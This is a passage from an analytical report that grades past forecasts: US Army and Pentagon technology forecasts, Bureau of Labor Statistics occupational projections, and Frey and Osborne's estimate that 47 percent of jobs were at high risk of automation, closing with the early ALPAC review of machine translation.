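The direction of this selection bias is hard to determine. Published forecasts may be bolder than private ones, since Kahn and Coates had books to sell and Merchant's employer sold machine tools. Private forecasts may have been more careful because the client's money was at stake. But they may also have been worse, because no outsider could challenge them and an executive who wanted a project approved had an incentive to promise an early date.

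## US defense studies of past technology forecasts

The US armed forces have published many of their old technology forecasts, while outsiders seldom see a company's. In 1945 the engineer Theodore von Kármán led a survey of future technology for the Army Air Forces. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes this survey as arguably the beginning of modern technology forecasting. Military planners look further ahead than most companies because a major weapons programme takes about two decades from concept to first use, and the science behind it can take another ten years.

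Researchers working in or for the US military have graded well over a thousand forecasts. Their accuracy figures for long-range forecasts run from 14 to 89 percent, and much of that range comes from differences in scoring methods.

### The Army's forecast of 1992

In the late 1980s the Army asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to forecast the technologies that would matter most in ground warfare. The council's committees finished their report, STAR21, in 1992. They looked about 15 years ahead in eight fields, from computing to weather science, and about 30 years ahead at 11 broader trends.

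Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) graded the report in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, which the Army's chief scientist had requested. They interviewed senior scientists, nearly all from Army laboratories, and each section received a grade from A to F. Ten of the 19 sections got a B, seven got a C and two, both on manufacturing, got a D. The overall grade was a C.

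Lyons and colleagues also sorted 104 topics into five lists. The committees got 28 topics about right and were wrong about 23. Progress was slower than they forecast in 27 and faster in six, and they missed 22. A few topics, including neural networks, are on two lists. Lyons and colleagues conclude that about a quarter of the predictions were about right, but their total includes the topics the committees never made predictions about. Without those, the share is a third. When the committees misjudged the pace of progress, they were too optimistic more than four times as often as too cautious.

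Lyons himself and a colleague at the National Defense University gave the section on computing, AI and robotics a C. The committees were right about the speed of computers. They were too cautious about cheap memory and distributed processing, in which many computers share a task, and too optimistic about software that would recognise targets, combine data from several sensors or apply rules collected from experts. They could extend a trend in computer speed, but they had no similar trend for predicting when a program would be able to recognise a tank.

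Some of the verdicts on AI and robotics look different now.

| Topic | Verdict in 2008 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and natural language | about right | computers converse fluently |
| Neural networks | wrong, or too optimistic | the basis of most AI |
| Expert systems | slower than forecast | largely superseded |
| Automatic target recognition | slower than forecast | in use on some drones |
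| Walking and leaping robots | wrong for the Army | on sale, with limited military use |
| AI in weather forecasting | had not flourished | major forecasting centres use it daily |

The 2008 grades were mostly fair, because the 15-year forecasts had reached their target date. The grades for the 30-year forecasts were provisional, because those forecasts were only about halfway to theirs. But an official who used the grades to guide research would have given up on neural networks four years before the current AI boom began.

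### What the Army's forecasters missed

The largest omissions were also in computing. The committees did not foresee the World Wide Web, the spread of wireless communication, search engines or the huge number of personal computers that would go online. They said nothing about the problem of securing military information on networks. Their technology forecasts also left out handheld GPS receivers and very small drones, although separate volumes on military systems covered both to some extent.

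Air Force advisers published a similar study in 1995 that did foresee the internet, wireless networks and handheld GPS. It came three years after the Army's, when people were already using the first web browsers. The Army's committees may have been just as good at forecasting, but they worked before the decade's most important development was visible.

The committees missed other robots because they failed to imagine a war in which the US Army would need them in large numbers. They expected military robotics to develop from smart mines and did not foresee that soldiers would use robots to deal with roadside bombs and enter caves. Yet the British Army had been using a remote-controlled machine called Wheelbarrow against bombs in Northern Ireland since 1972. Even an accurate forecast of when a robot will work doesn't show whether an army will need many of them.

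The scientists who graded STAR21 thought such studies were worth repeating because they helped justify plans and budgets to Army leaders, rather than for the scientists' own information. A laboratory that uses a forecast this way has little reason to want its doubtful projects left out, which may help explain why so many of the errors were optimistic. Lyons and colleagues recommended using outside committees, balancing their membership and studying fewer fields at once. They also thought that 30 years was very likely too far ahead to forecast, and that it is difficult to see much beyond five years in some fast-moving fields.

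### Eighty-one statements about 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a much more favourable verdict. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director. They searched for publications from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare in 2020, and chose a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on military technology, the findings of an Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer.

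From these they took 81 statements, such as one that a tank would fire laser-guided munitions. They left out statements that were too vague to check, purely naval or airborne, or about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They also removed the forecasters' hedges, so a statement that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well became a statement that it would be available.

Ten senior civilian Army scientists then judged the statements, with at least four scoring each one from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). They usually chose 0 or 1. A technology counted as available if anyone in any developed country had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

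The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also give two higher figures. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81 percent) were at least half true, and 72 (89 percent) pointed to a direction of research that had advanced and that people were still pursuing. This last measure is very generous, because a forecast of an electromagnetic gun could meet it even if the gun never reached the battlefield, as long as laboratories kept making progress and spending money on it.

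Kott and Perconti repeated the result for NATO, the Western military alliance, in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025). They describe accuracy as "76% or better" depending on the definition, and say that such forecasts can inform NATO's decisions about research. Under a stricter definition, which requires a statement to be more than half true, accuracy falls to 73 percent, or 59 of the 81 statements.

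### Information and physical technologies

The 38 statements about sensors, electronic and cyber warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand, or 35 times in a thousand if half-true statements count as failures. Albright similarly found that Kahn and Wiener did best on computing.

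The test treats the statements as independent, but many describe versions of the same idea. For example, several statements about command systems involve a network that combines data from drones and other sensors into a picture for commanders. If one came true, others probably would too. The evidence for the gap is therefore weaker than the calculation suggests.

Weapons that fire at targets in direct view had the lowest score, 0.50, partly because the group had only nine statements and some contradicted each other. One was that aircraft would have lasers that could destroy other aircraft, and another was that no ground vehicle or aircraft would have laser weapons. Two more contradicted each other in the same way about electromagnetic guns. At most two of these four could come true, so the group could not have scored above 0.78 even if every other statement had been right.

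### What does 0.76 mean?

The 76 percent score depends on how difficult the statements were, so it is not the chance that a new military forecast will come true. One prediction was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield, which was a safe bet in the late 1990s. Another was that drones would serve as scouts, as they already had for Israel over Lebanon in 1982. Others were much bolder, such as a combat vehicle that would hover just above the ground. As with Kahn and Wiener's list, nobody recorded what other people expected at the time, so there is no way to tell how much of the score reflects skill.

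Without probabilities, the score also cannot show whether the forecasters were overconfident. If they were 95 percent sure of each statement, they should have expected about 77 successes and were badly overconfident. If they thought each had an even chance of being right, they were far too cautious. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they had to ignore one forecaster's long discussion of uncertainty.

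The missing probabilities matter to anyone who wants to use the forecasts. A common measure of probabilistic forecasts, the Brier score, takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it and averages the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose that exactly 76 percent of the statements came true and that a planner had given every one of them the same probability *p*. The planner's score would be:

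0.76(1 − *p*)² + 0.24*p*²

Forecasts that are right three-quarters of the time are of little use to a planner who takes them at face value. A planner who treated every statement as certain would get a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 of one who knew nothing and gave each an even chance. Giving each statement a 76 percent chance would lower the score to 0.18, but only someone who already knew the overall success rate could have done that. Knowing the separate rates for information and physical technologies would lower it only slightly more, to 0.17.

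The 0.76 score also barely measures timing, because a technology that appeared in 2001 counts as a full success for 2020, just like one that appeared in 2019. It also leaves out technologies that nobody on the list predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a far more profound limitation than the judges' subjectivity, and write that failing to forecast a technology is as serious as forecasting one that never appears. Lyons and colleagues did count omissions, and their computing section got a lower grade than the sections on biotechnology and materials. Computing forecasts may look unusually good mainly when graders check only the predictions forecasters made.

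### Which methods worked best?

The Pentagon's research office also wanted to know which forecasting methods were most accurate. It hired the Tauri Group, a consulting firm that later became Bryce, to grade technology forecasts made by different methods. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) published the results for the first sample of about 310 forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*.

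Mullins, who later graded long-term forecasts for Open Philanthropy, extended the work in a 2012 report. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, but could verify only 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing, and forecasts based on numerical trends did best.

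Fye and colleagues used the same 30 percent test of success that Mullins used in her later study. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39 percent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead passed this test, but only 14 percent of longer ones did. They describe their own figure of 0.76 as far higher, but the two studies scored forecasts differently. If a technology forecast in 1995 for 2020 had arrived in 2003, Kott and Perconti's judges would mark the forecast as true, while Fye and colleagues would mark it as a failure because the technology came before the middle of 2012.

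Fye and colleagues looked at nine features of each forecast, and only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. People often quote their other findings as general rules about forecasting. We can check those findings against Mullins's 2018 study, which applied the same test of success to different documents.

Longer forecasts did worse, with only 14 percent succeeding, even though the test is more lenient for them. It allows a three-year forecast to miss by less than a year and a twenty-year forecast to miss by six. But Mullins found no such decline among forecasts of ten years or more. About 34 percent of ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did 33 percent of those for 11 to 20 years and 37 percent of those for longer periods. Among the technology forecasts alone, 37 percent succeeded, more than twice the 14 percent rate for long forecasts. The success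 rate evidently depends a great deal on which documents are chosen.

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods predicted timing most accurately, but that expert methods produced the most forecasts that came true, whether on time or not. This may be because specialists know what is feasible, while trends show how fast a technology is advancing. The wording of the forecasts could also explain the difference, since a forecast that "robots will be used in combat" is easier to fulfil than one that a robot will reach a stated speed.

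The later study supports only half of this rule. Among the methods with a reasonable sample, trend forecasts again did best on timing, with a success rate of 49 percent against 17 percent for expert surveys. But the events they predicted were also more likely to have happened at all. About two-thirds had, compared with a third of those in the expert surveys.

**Among forecast events that have happened, timing errors are as often late as early.** In the 2018 study, 236 of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis had a timing error to measure. If half of those events came early and half late, and all the others count as late, about 72 percent of the forecasts were too optimistic. This figure is rough because some forecasts concerned economic or population levels that may never be reached, but it is closer to the experience of the Army's 1992 committees than an even split would be.

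Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic machines were more accurate than others, but they could not tell why from their data. The steady improvement of computer hardware is the obvious candidate, though it is a less convincing explanation for robots, which also depend on motors, batteries and software that works in unfamiliar places.

Kott has also argued for using numerical trends. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott 2019) compares weapons from longbows to tanks by the energy they can direct at a target per unit of time and weight. This figure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. The method is appealing but risky, because the pace can change. Someone who extended the old trend from 1830 would have expected the figure to double by 1890, but at the new rate it rose sixteenfold.

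Kott thinks better forecasting in the 1990s would have shown that the technology for Future Combat Systems, an ambitious Army programme to replace its armoured vehicles, was decades away. The Army cancelled the programme in 2009. Lyons and colleagues give the example of a gun that used an electric pulse to ignite its charge. It had seemed certain to be part of the programme, but it needed too much power to be practical on a vehicle.

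### Muehlhauser's objections

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, concluded that it is hard to learn much from any of this work. He gave seven reasons, including vague wording, missing probabilities, weak baselines and weak incentives. Some precise forecasts are also impossible to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources had no figures for that year, so the analysts had to do some guessing.

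The other two reasons are more damaging to the comparison of methods. Nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random, so a difference in accuracy could come from the subject, the period or the people involved. Nearly all the expert-survey forecasts in Mullins's 2018 study came from RAND's 1964 study, and half of the trend forecasts came from a single United Nations report on urban and rural population. City populations change slowly, whereas RAND's experts had to predict when machines that did not yet exist would arrive. Even among the trend forecasts, the success rate ranged from 20 percent in a United Nations report on agriculture to 68 percent in a NASA report on space.

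Muehlhauser also doubts that old forecasting exercises resemble new ones closely enough to be a guide. Tetlock's research avoids most of the other problems, but the forecasts he called long-term in his main results, published in 2005, usually covered only three to five years. People sometimes cite these results as evidence that accuracy falls to chance after five years. Muehlhauser went back to the figures and found a smaller decline than he had assumed.

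He also found a flaw in how the study he had commissioned treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen, which suits inventions better than quantities. For example, a 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 that year and reached 380 about five years later. The test allows an error of more than eight years for a forecast of that length, so this one would pass, even though it overestimated the increase by about a quarter. The test therefore tends to favour forecasts of things that change steadily, which people often make by extending trends.

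### What survives

Numerical methods are plausibly better at predicting when a technology will arrive, but these studies can't show how much of the advantage comes from the method. The evidence that experts are better at judging whether something will happen is weaker still, because the pattern didn't hold in the only later sample. Forecasts about information technology have the better record in several studies with different graders, so that pattern is probably real. AI may still be hard to forecast, since the STAR21 committees did well on computer speed but badly on neural networks, expert systems and target recognition.

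The low success rates for dates are harder to dismiss. Muehlhauser's objections to baselines and causes don't affect them, because a planner who needs a date cares how often events happen near the forecast date, whatever the reason. Vague wording probably explains some of the failures, but the graders had already excluded the vaguest forecasts. Even in the later, more favourable sample, about 63 percent of long-range technology forecasts failed a test that allows a twenty-year forecast to miss by six years. Under that test, a 2026 forecast that AI will reach some level of ability in 2046 would count as correct if AI reached it in any year from 2040 to 2052.

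## Official US job projections and the 47 percent estimate

The defence studies graded forecasts of machines, but governments need forecasts of jobs to plan schools or retraining. Researchers have checked two American job forecasts against later employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which supplied the projections for the 1966 automation commission, still projects employment in hundreds of occupations ten years ahead. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, economist Carl Benedikt Frey and machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. BLS analysts start from how employers have staffed their businesses so far, whereas Frey and Osborne started from what engineers thought machines could do.

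### How BLS builds its projections

BLS first projects the labour force and the economy, assuming full employment in the final year, and works out how many people each industry will employ. It then multiplies each industry's total by the share of its workers in each occupation. If an industry will have 200,000 workers and 5 percent will be clerks, BLS projects 10,000 clerks in that industry.

BLS analysts account for much of the effect of new technology when they decide whether an occupation's current share of an industry's jobs will still apply. For example, BLS lowers the share of sales managers at car dealers because it expects online sales to reduce the need for showroom staff. In *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, Handel, a sociologist who worked at BLS, writes that analysts typically change a share by about 10 percent if the occupation is large or the trend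 is mature, and by 20 to 30 percent otherwise. They can change it by as much as 50 percent, but only after careful thought. A 20 percent cut would leave the industry in the example with 8,000 clerks.

Analysts also distinguish between a technology working, some companies introducing it, and its use spreading. They don't cut an occupation's share merely because a machine can do the work. This caution guards against the mistake RAND's panel made about office jobs in 1964, but it may also make BLS react late if a technology spreads quickly.

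### How BLS grades itself

For 2008–18, BLS correctly projected whether 78 percent of occupations would grow or shrink. For 2014–24, it did so for 86 percent of occupational groups, according to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*. Groups and individual occupations aren't directly comparable, so the higher figure doesn't show that the projections improved.

The 86 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because employment usually grows. Eighteen of the 22 major occupational groups grew between 2014 and 2024, so predicting growth for every group would have been right 82 percent of the time. It is also unclear which groups the 86 percent covers. BLS expected two of the 22 to shrink, and four did. BLS was therefore right about 20 groups (91 percent) if both expected declines happened, 18 (82 percent) if only one did, and 16 (73 percent) if neither did. None of these is 86 percent,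 so BLS may have counted smaller groups as well.

The 78 percent is better evidence of skill. BLS figures published in 2022 show that about 42 percent of individual occupations shrank between 1999 and 2018, so predicting growth for all of them would have been right only about 58 percent of the time. But BLS did much worse at projecting which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole, a question that matters more to someone choosing a career. It was right only 52 percent of the time in 2008–18.

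BLS also compares its projections with a naive baseline in which every occupation keeps its current share of employment. Each error in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between projected and actual shares, in percentage points.

| | BLS error | Baseline error | BLS was closer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major groups, 2008–18 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 16 of 22 |
| Individual occupations, 2008–18 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 413 of 737 |
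| Major groups, 2014–24 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 13 of 22 |
| Individual occupations, 2014–24 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 475 of 820 |

Because the baseline assumes no change, its error equals how much the mix of jobs changed. The BLS projections reduced that error by 14 to 17 percent for the major groups and by 7 percent for individual occupations.

The clearest example is office and administrative support, the group that computers have affected most directly. BLS twice predicted correctly that the group's share of employment would fall, but it greatly underestimated the decline. It projected a fall of 0.3 percentage points between 2008 and 2018, and the share fell by about 3.1. For 2014–24 it projected a fall of 0.6 points, and the share fell by 2.1.

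Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds the same pattern across the whole job market. BLS often gets the direction right but has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. His most striking example is data scientists. BLS projected that their number would grow by 23 percent, and it grew by 553 percent. Some of that growth may come from relabelling existing jobs, since the official classification had no separate code for data scientists until 2018.

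The baseline for occupations is also easy to beat. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* explains that for industries and the labour force, the baseline extends the trend of the previous ten years. For occupations, it assumes no change, although many occupations have been growing or shrinking steadily for decades. BLS didn't evaluate its 2010–20 projections because the pandemic had distorted employment in 2020.

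### Did simple trends do better?

In *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, the Cornell researchers Bishop and Carter (1991) tested BLS's 1981 projections against the harder baseline and found that BLS had badly underestimated the growth of skilled work. BLS expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to account for 28 percent of employment growth between 1978 and 1990, but they accounted for 52 percent of the growth up to 1989. It expected machine operators, labourers, farm labourers and service workers to provide 34 percent, but they provided 9 percent. The number of managers grew by 57 percent instead of the projected 20 percent, an error of 3.4 million jobs.

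Bishop and Carter then made their own forecast by extending the trend in each group's share of employment. For example, a share that rose from 10 to 11 percent between 1972 and 1980 grew by a factor of 1.1 in eight years, so nine more years at that rate would bring it to 11 × 1.1^(9/8), or about 12.2 percent. They scaled the projected shares to add up to 100 percent. Their average error for 1989 was 6.5 percent of a group's 1980 employment, about half the 13 percent error in the BLS projections.

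That comparison favors the trend, because Bishop and Carter started from 1980 and BLS started from 1978. A fairer test compares each forecast with the assumption that all groups would grow at the same rate over the forecast's own period. The BLS forecast had 37 percent less error than that assumption, and the simple trend had 52 percent less. Bishop and Carter also tried a version that corrected for unemployment, which they considered sounder in principle because 1980 was a recession year. It had 38 percent less error, nearly the same improvement as BLS. The simple trend did better partly because the recession had exaggerated the growth of white-collar work, and the exaggerated rate happened to be close to the later growth rate.

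The bureau's own earlier work is better evidence for using trends. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, its analysts assumed that past changes in staffing would continue unless they had reason to think otherwise. Their projections for 1966–75 and 1970–80 reduced the error by 59 and 45 percent. By 1981 BLS had switched to a new survey with little history, so in most industries it assumed that staffing would stay the same. But Bishop and Carter's trend-based method missed the slowdown in clerical hiring because businesses had bought only 600,000 microcomputers by 1980, too few to have affected the trend.

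Handel replies that critics mistook one bad episode for a permanent flaw. By his measure, the projections for 1984–95 were good and those for 1988–2000 were very good. This is a reasonable defence of the average projection, but he also says that the BLS performed poorly in the 1980s because change was rapid. If AI causes another period of rapid change, the bureau's record in ordinary decades will be a poor guide to its accuracy.

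### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, used O\*NET, a government database of the tasks and skills in each American occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions and chose 70 occupations they felt sure how to classify. They labelled an occupation 1 if existing computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, provided enough data were available, and 0 if it could not. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, count 37 occupations labelled 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers and paralegals. The 33 labelled 0 include surgeons, judges and hairdressers.

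Frey and Osborne then picked nine O\*NET measures to represent three obstacles to automation. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Negotiation, persuasion, social perceptiveness and caring for others stood for social intelligence.

A statistical program called a classifier learned how the 70 labels varied with the nine measures and extended the pattern to all 702 occupations in the data. For each occupation it computed a score *f* and turned the score into a probability:

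*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a score of 2 gives 88 percent. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability was at least 70 percent and low risk if it was below 30 percent. High-risk occupations accounted for 47 percent of American employment in 2010, medium-risk ones for 19 percent and low-risk ones for 33 percent.

The researchers tested the classifier by training it on half the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. Given a random occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the classifier ranked the one labelled 1 higher about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the labels fitted the nine measures consistently, but not that the labels were right, because the test used no employment data or working machines.

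The 47 percent estimate also depends on the cut-off for high risk. Coelli and Borland recalculated it for employees only and got 48 percent with the original cut-off, 64 percent with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 percent with a cut-off of 0.9. These figures count every worker in a high-risk occupation, so they differ from the share of jobs that the probabilities imply machines could do. For example, if ten occupations of equal size each had a probability of 0.7, all their workers would count as high risk, but we should expect only seven of the occupations to be automatable.

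### What they predicted, and what governments made of it

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They described the high-risk jobs as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not allow for wages, regulation or public resistance, and they did not count the jobs that new technology might create. They also warned that they had ignored machines that take over part of a job and free the worker for other tasks.

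In bolder passages, Frey and Osborne argued that truck driving and legal writing "will soon be automated" and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. On that reading, a first wave of automation would replace most workers in transport, logistics and office support. Automation would then slow until engineers learned to automate work that requires creative and social intelligence. Coelli and Borland object that the apparent gap between the waves is probably a product of the method, because a classifier trained on an even split of ones and zeros will tend to give most occupations a probability near zero or one.

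The estimate spread quickly through government. In the 2016 *Economic Report of the President*, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers combined the scores with wage data and reported that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4 percent of those paying more than $40. The International Labour Organization put 56 percent of jobs in five South-East Asian countries at high risk, as Handel notes in his survey of the estimate's influence. Researchers made similar estimates for many other countries, often by applying the American probabilities directly. This method is doubtful in low-wage countries, since Frey and Osborne said that low wages slow automation.

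In December 2016, the White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* gave a more specific estimate: self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. Officials started with about 3.7 million driving jobs and estimated what share of each type self-driving vehicles could replace. The share was 80 to 100 percent for the 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers, but only 30 to 40 percent for school bus drivers, who also look after children. The estimate had no timeline and did not subtract any new jobs.

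Ten years later, most of those jobs still exist. BLS counted about 2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2018 and about 2.2 million in 2024. Driverless freight trucks began commercial service in Texas only in 2025. The White House estimate gave no deadline, so it isn't strictly wrong, but it would have been a poor reason to expect mass unemployment among drivers within a decade.

### Testing the scores against employment

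Coelli and Borland find the labels the weakest part of the method. The workshop rated accountants and auditors fully automatable, although their tasks included interviewing staff and advising managers on a company's finances. It also assumed that enough data would be available, which ignored the work of gathering it. Of the 13 analytical occupations the workshop rated automatable, 12 involve at least an average amount of information gathering.

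They also found that occupations demanding more dexterity received higher probabilities on average, even though Frey and Osborne had named dexterity as an obstacle to automation. Manual jobs usually need less originality and persuasion, which the classifier weighted more heavily than dexterity. Fast-food cooks, dishwashers and sewing-machine operators all had the label 1.

Coelli and Borland tested the scores against the growth of 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018. High-risk occupations grew by about 7 percent and the rest by about 11 percent. The difference was in the expected direction, but the scores accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.15.

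An older classification, which economists have used since 2003, tracked job growth better. It sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are mental or manual. Routine mental jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by only 1 or 2 percent from 2013 to 2018, while the other three types grew by 11 or 12 percent. Once Coelli and Borland allowed for these types, the scores had no clear relationship with growth. The older classification therefore already captured most of what the scores got right, since 81 percent of routine mental employment was in the high-risk group.

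The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran a wider test on its own estimates. To make them, its researchers looked at the tasks that individual workers reported instead of treating every job in an occupation as the same. The OECD reports that 14 percent of jobs across countries were at high risk by this method, and 10 percent in the United States. The data may explain part of the gap between these figures and 47 percent. Coelli and Borland argue that a related American estimate of 9 percent was low mainly because it used only 39 broad occupational groups, which hid the differences between the occupations within them.

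The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compares estimates of automation risk with employment in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by an average of 6 percent in the riskier half of 38 occupations and 18 percent in the safer half, with each occupation weighted equally. It fell most, by 13.5 percent, among miscellaneous clerical workers. But food preparation assistants, who had the highest estimated risk, had the second-fastest growth.

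Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth. The OECD suggests that automation also raises productivity, which lowers prices and increases demand. The test therefore supports using risk scores to rank occupations, but not to predict how many people will have work. It can't confirm the 47 percent figure, because it was a test of a different estimate.

In a 2022 article for BLS, Handel checked what had happened to 27 occupations that writers on automation use as examples, including truck drivers, cashiers, lawyers and translators. BLS had projected that their combined employment would grow by 7.8 percent between 2008 and 2018. It grew by 7.5 percent, slightly faster than total employment.

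The close match hides large errors in both directions. BLS expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 3 percent, and it fell by 41. It expected 8 percent growth for ticket and reservation agents, whose numbers fell by a fifth. But the number of customer service representatives grew by 32 percent instead of the projected 18, and the number of interpreters and translators grew by 49 percent instead of 22.

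Handel also shows that rapid decline is unusual. Only about 15 percent of occupations, accounting for 9 percent of jobs, shrank by a quarter or more per decade between 1999 and 2018. He compares this with a forecast that 47 percent of all jobs would disappear in 20 years, but Frey and Osborne didn't make that forecast. His figures are therefore stronger evidence against the popular version of their estimate than against the original.

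### Office and call-centre jobs up to late 2026

All these tests end before chatbots became common in late 2022. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), the first test to include the following two years, covers 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in the occupations Frey and Osborne had rated high risk and 6 percent in the medium-risk ones, and grew by 8 percent in the low-risk ones.

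The medium-risk occupations did worst because the high-risk group includes fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131 percent. Each occupation counts equally in the average, whatever its size. Without fashion models, the high-risk average would also be about −6 percent. The 70 occupations are an unusual sample, because they come from lists of the jobs to which Microsoft's Copilot chatbot seemed most and least applicable.

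Among the occupations on those lists, employment grew by 4 percent over the five years where Copilot was most applicable and fell by 1 percent where it was least applicable. Up to 2024, the 2013 scores were therefore a better guide to which jobs would shrink than a measure based on actual AI use. That may not last, since employment in the most applicable group fell slightly in 2024.

The BLS projections for 2019–29 are halfway through their period, so they can be set beside the same figures.

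| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Actual change, 2008–18 | BLS projection, 2019–29 | Actual change, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% | −14% | −51% |
| Forklift and other industrial truck drivers | 0.93 | +1% | +3% | +28% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0.69 | 0% | 0% | −8% |
| Personal financial advisers | 0.58 | +30% | +4% | +29% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +32% | −2% | −7% |
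| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +49% | +20% | −9% |
| Journalists | 0.07 | −28% | −11% | −6% |

BLS again expected too little change. Telemarketing jobs fell more than three times as far in five years as BLS had projected for ten. The number of interpreters and translators had risen by half while translation software improved, which made the occupation one of the best arguments against fears of automation. Their numbers have since fallen, although BLS projected further growth. The figures for 2019–24 leave out the self-employed, so some of the decline may reflect translators becoming freelancers.

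Customer service employment has also started to fall. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, Revelio Labs (2026) reports that employment in the world's call centres is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. At the current pace of about 2 percent a year, call-centre employment would take about 35 years to halve. Companies may also be moving work abroad, since The Straits Times (2026) reports that the contact-centre and business-process industry in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

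The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that American white-collar employment as a whole had also fallen, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs (Axios, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). They estimate that white-collar employment is 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend, and attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They name AI as a possible cause, but higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic are also possible causes. The estimate also depends on how reliable the pre-pandemic trend is.

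These losses only partly fit the forecast by Frey and Osborne, who rated most office support work high risk but most management, business and finance jobs low risk. The white-collar total combines the two groups.

### Wrong or early?

As a forecast of employment, the 47 percent estimate has been wrong so far. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and most high-risk occupations still employ large numbers of people. Handel expects the high-risk group's share of employment to fall by only two to four percentage points between 2010 and 2030. But Frey and Osborne said they were not forecasting employment, so the mistake was mainly made by people who used their figure as a forecast.

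The 47 percent estimate is harder to grade as a forecast of what machines could do. Frey and Osborne acknowledge that nobody can tell whether an occupation is automatable until someone has automated it. Because the forecast covers an unspecified number of years, a defender can always say it is too early to judge. The fairest deadline is their own "decade or two", which runs out in 2033.

The forecast already looks wrong about which tasks machines would learn first. Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that highly creative occupations would be automated "in the next decades", and they expected social intelligence to be hard to automate too. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as those written by humans. In a 2025 study, several chatbots averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people.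 Broady and colleagues also cite Anthropic's estimate that AI could automate nearly 75 percent of programming tasks. Robots have improved as well, but roofers, dishwashers and forklift drivers, all rated high risk, still do most of their work manually.

Even if machines can do 47 percent of jobs by 2033, the forecast could therefore still be wrong, because those jobs could be different from the ones it identified. For anyone using the estimate to plan, the list of occupations mattered more than the total. An official who relied on the list in 2013 might have advised truck drivers to retrain as editors, whom Frey and Osborne gave only a 5.5 percent chance of automation. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of editors fell by 1 percent, while the number of truck drivers continued to grow.

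## Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

Frey and Osborne's estimate runs to 2033, but many forecasts about AI itself have already come due. The best-known ones from the 1960s were decades too early, while since about 2016 researchers and professional forecasters have often predicted advances too late. But two government reviews from the early years were sceptical and mostly right over their own periods.

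### Two sceptical reviews

By 1964 American agencies had been funding machine translation research for about ten years, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy formed a committee known as ALPAC, which published its report, *Language and Machines*, in 1966. The report defined machine translation as producing useful text in another language with no human editing. The committee saw no machine translation of general scientific writing "in immediate prospect". It gave no date, but thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely.

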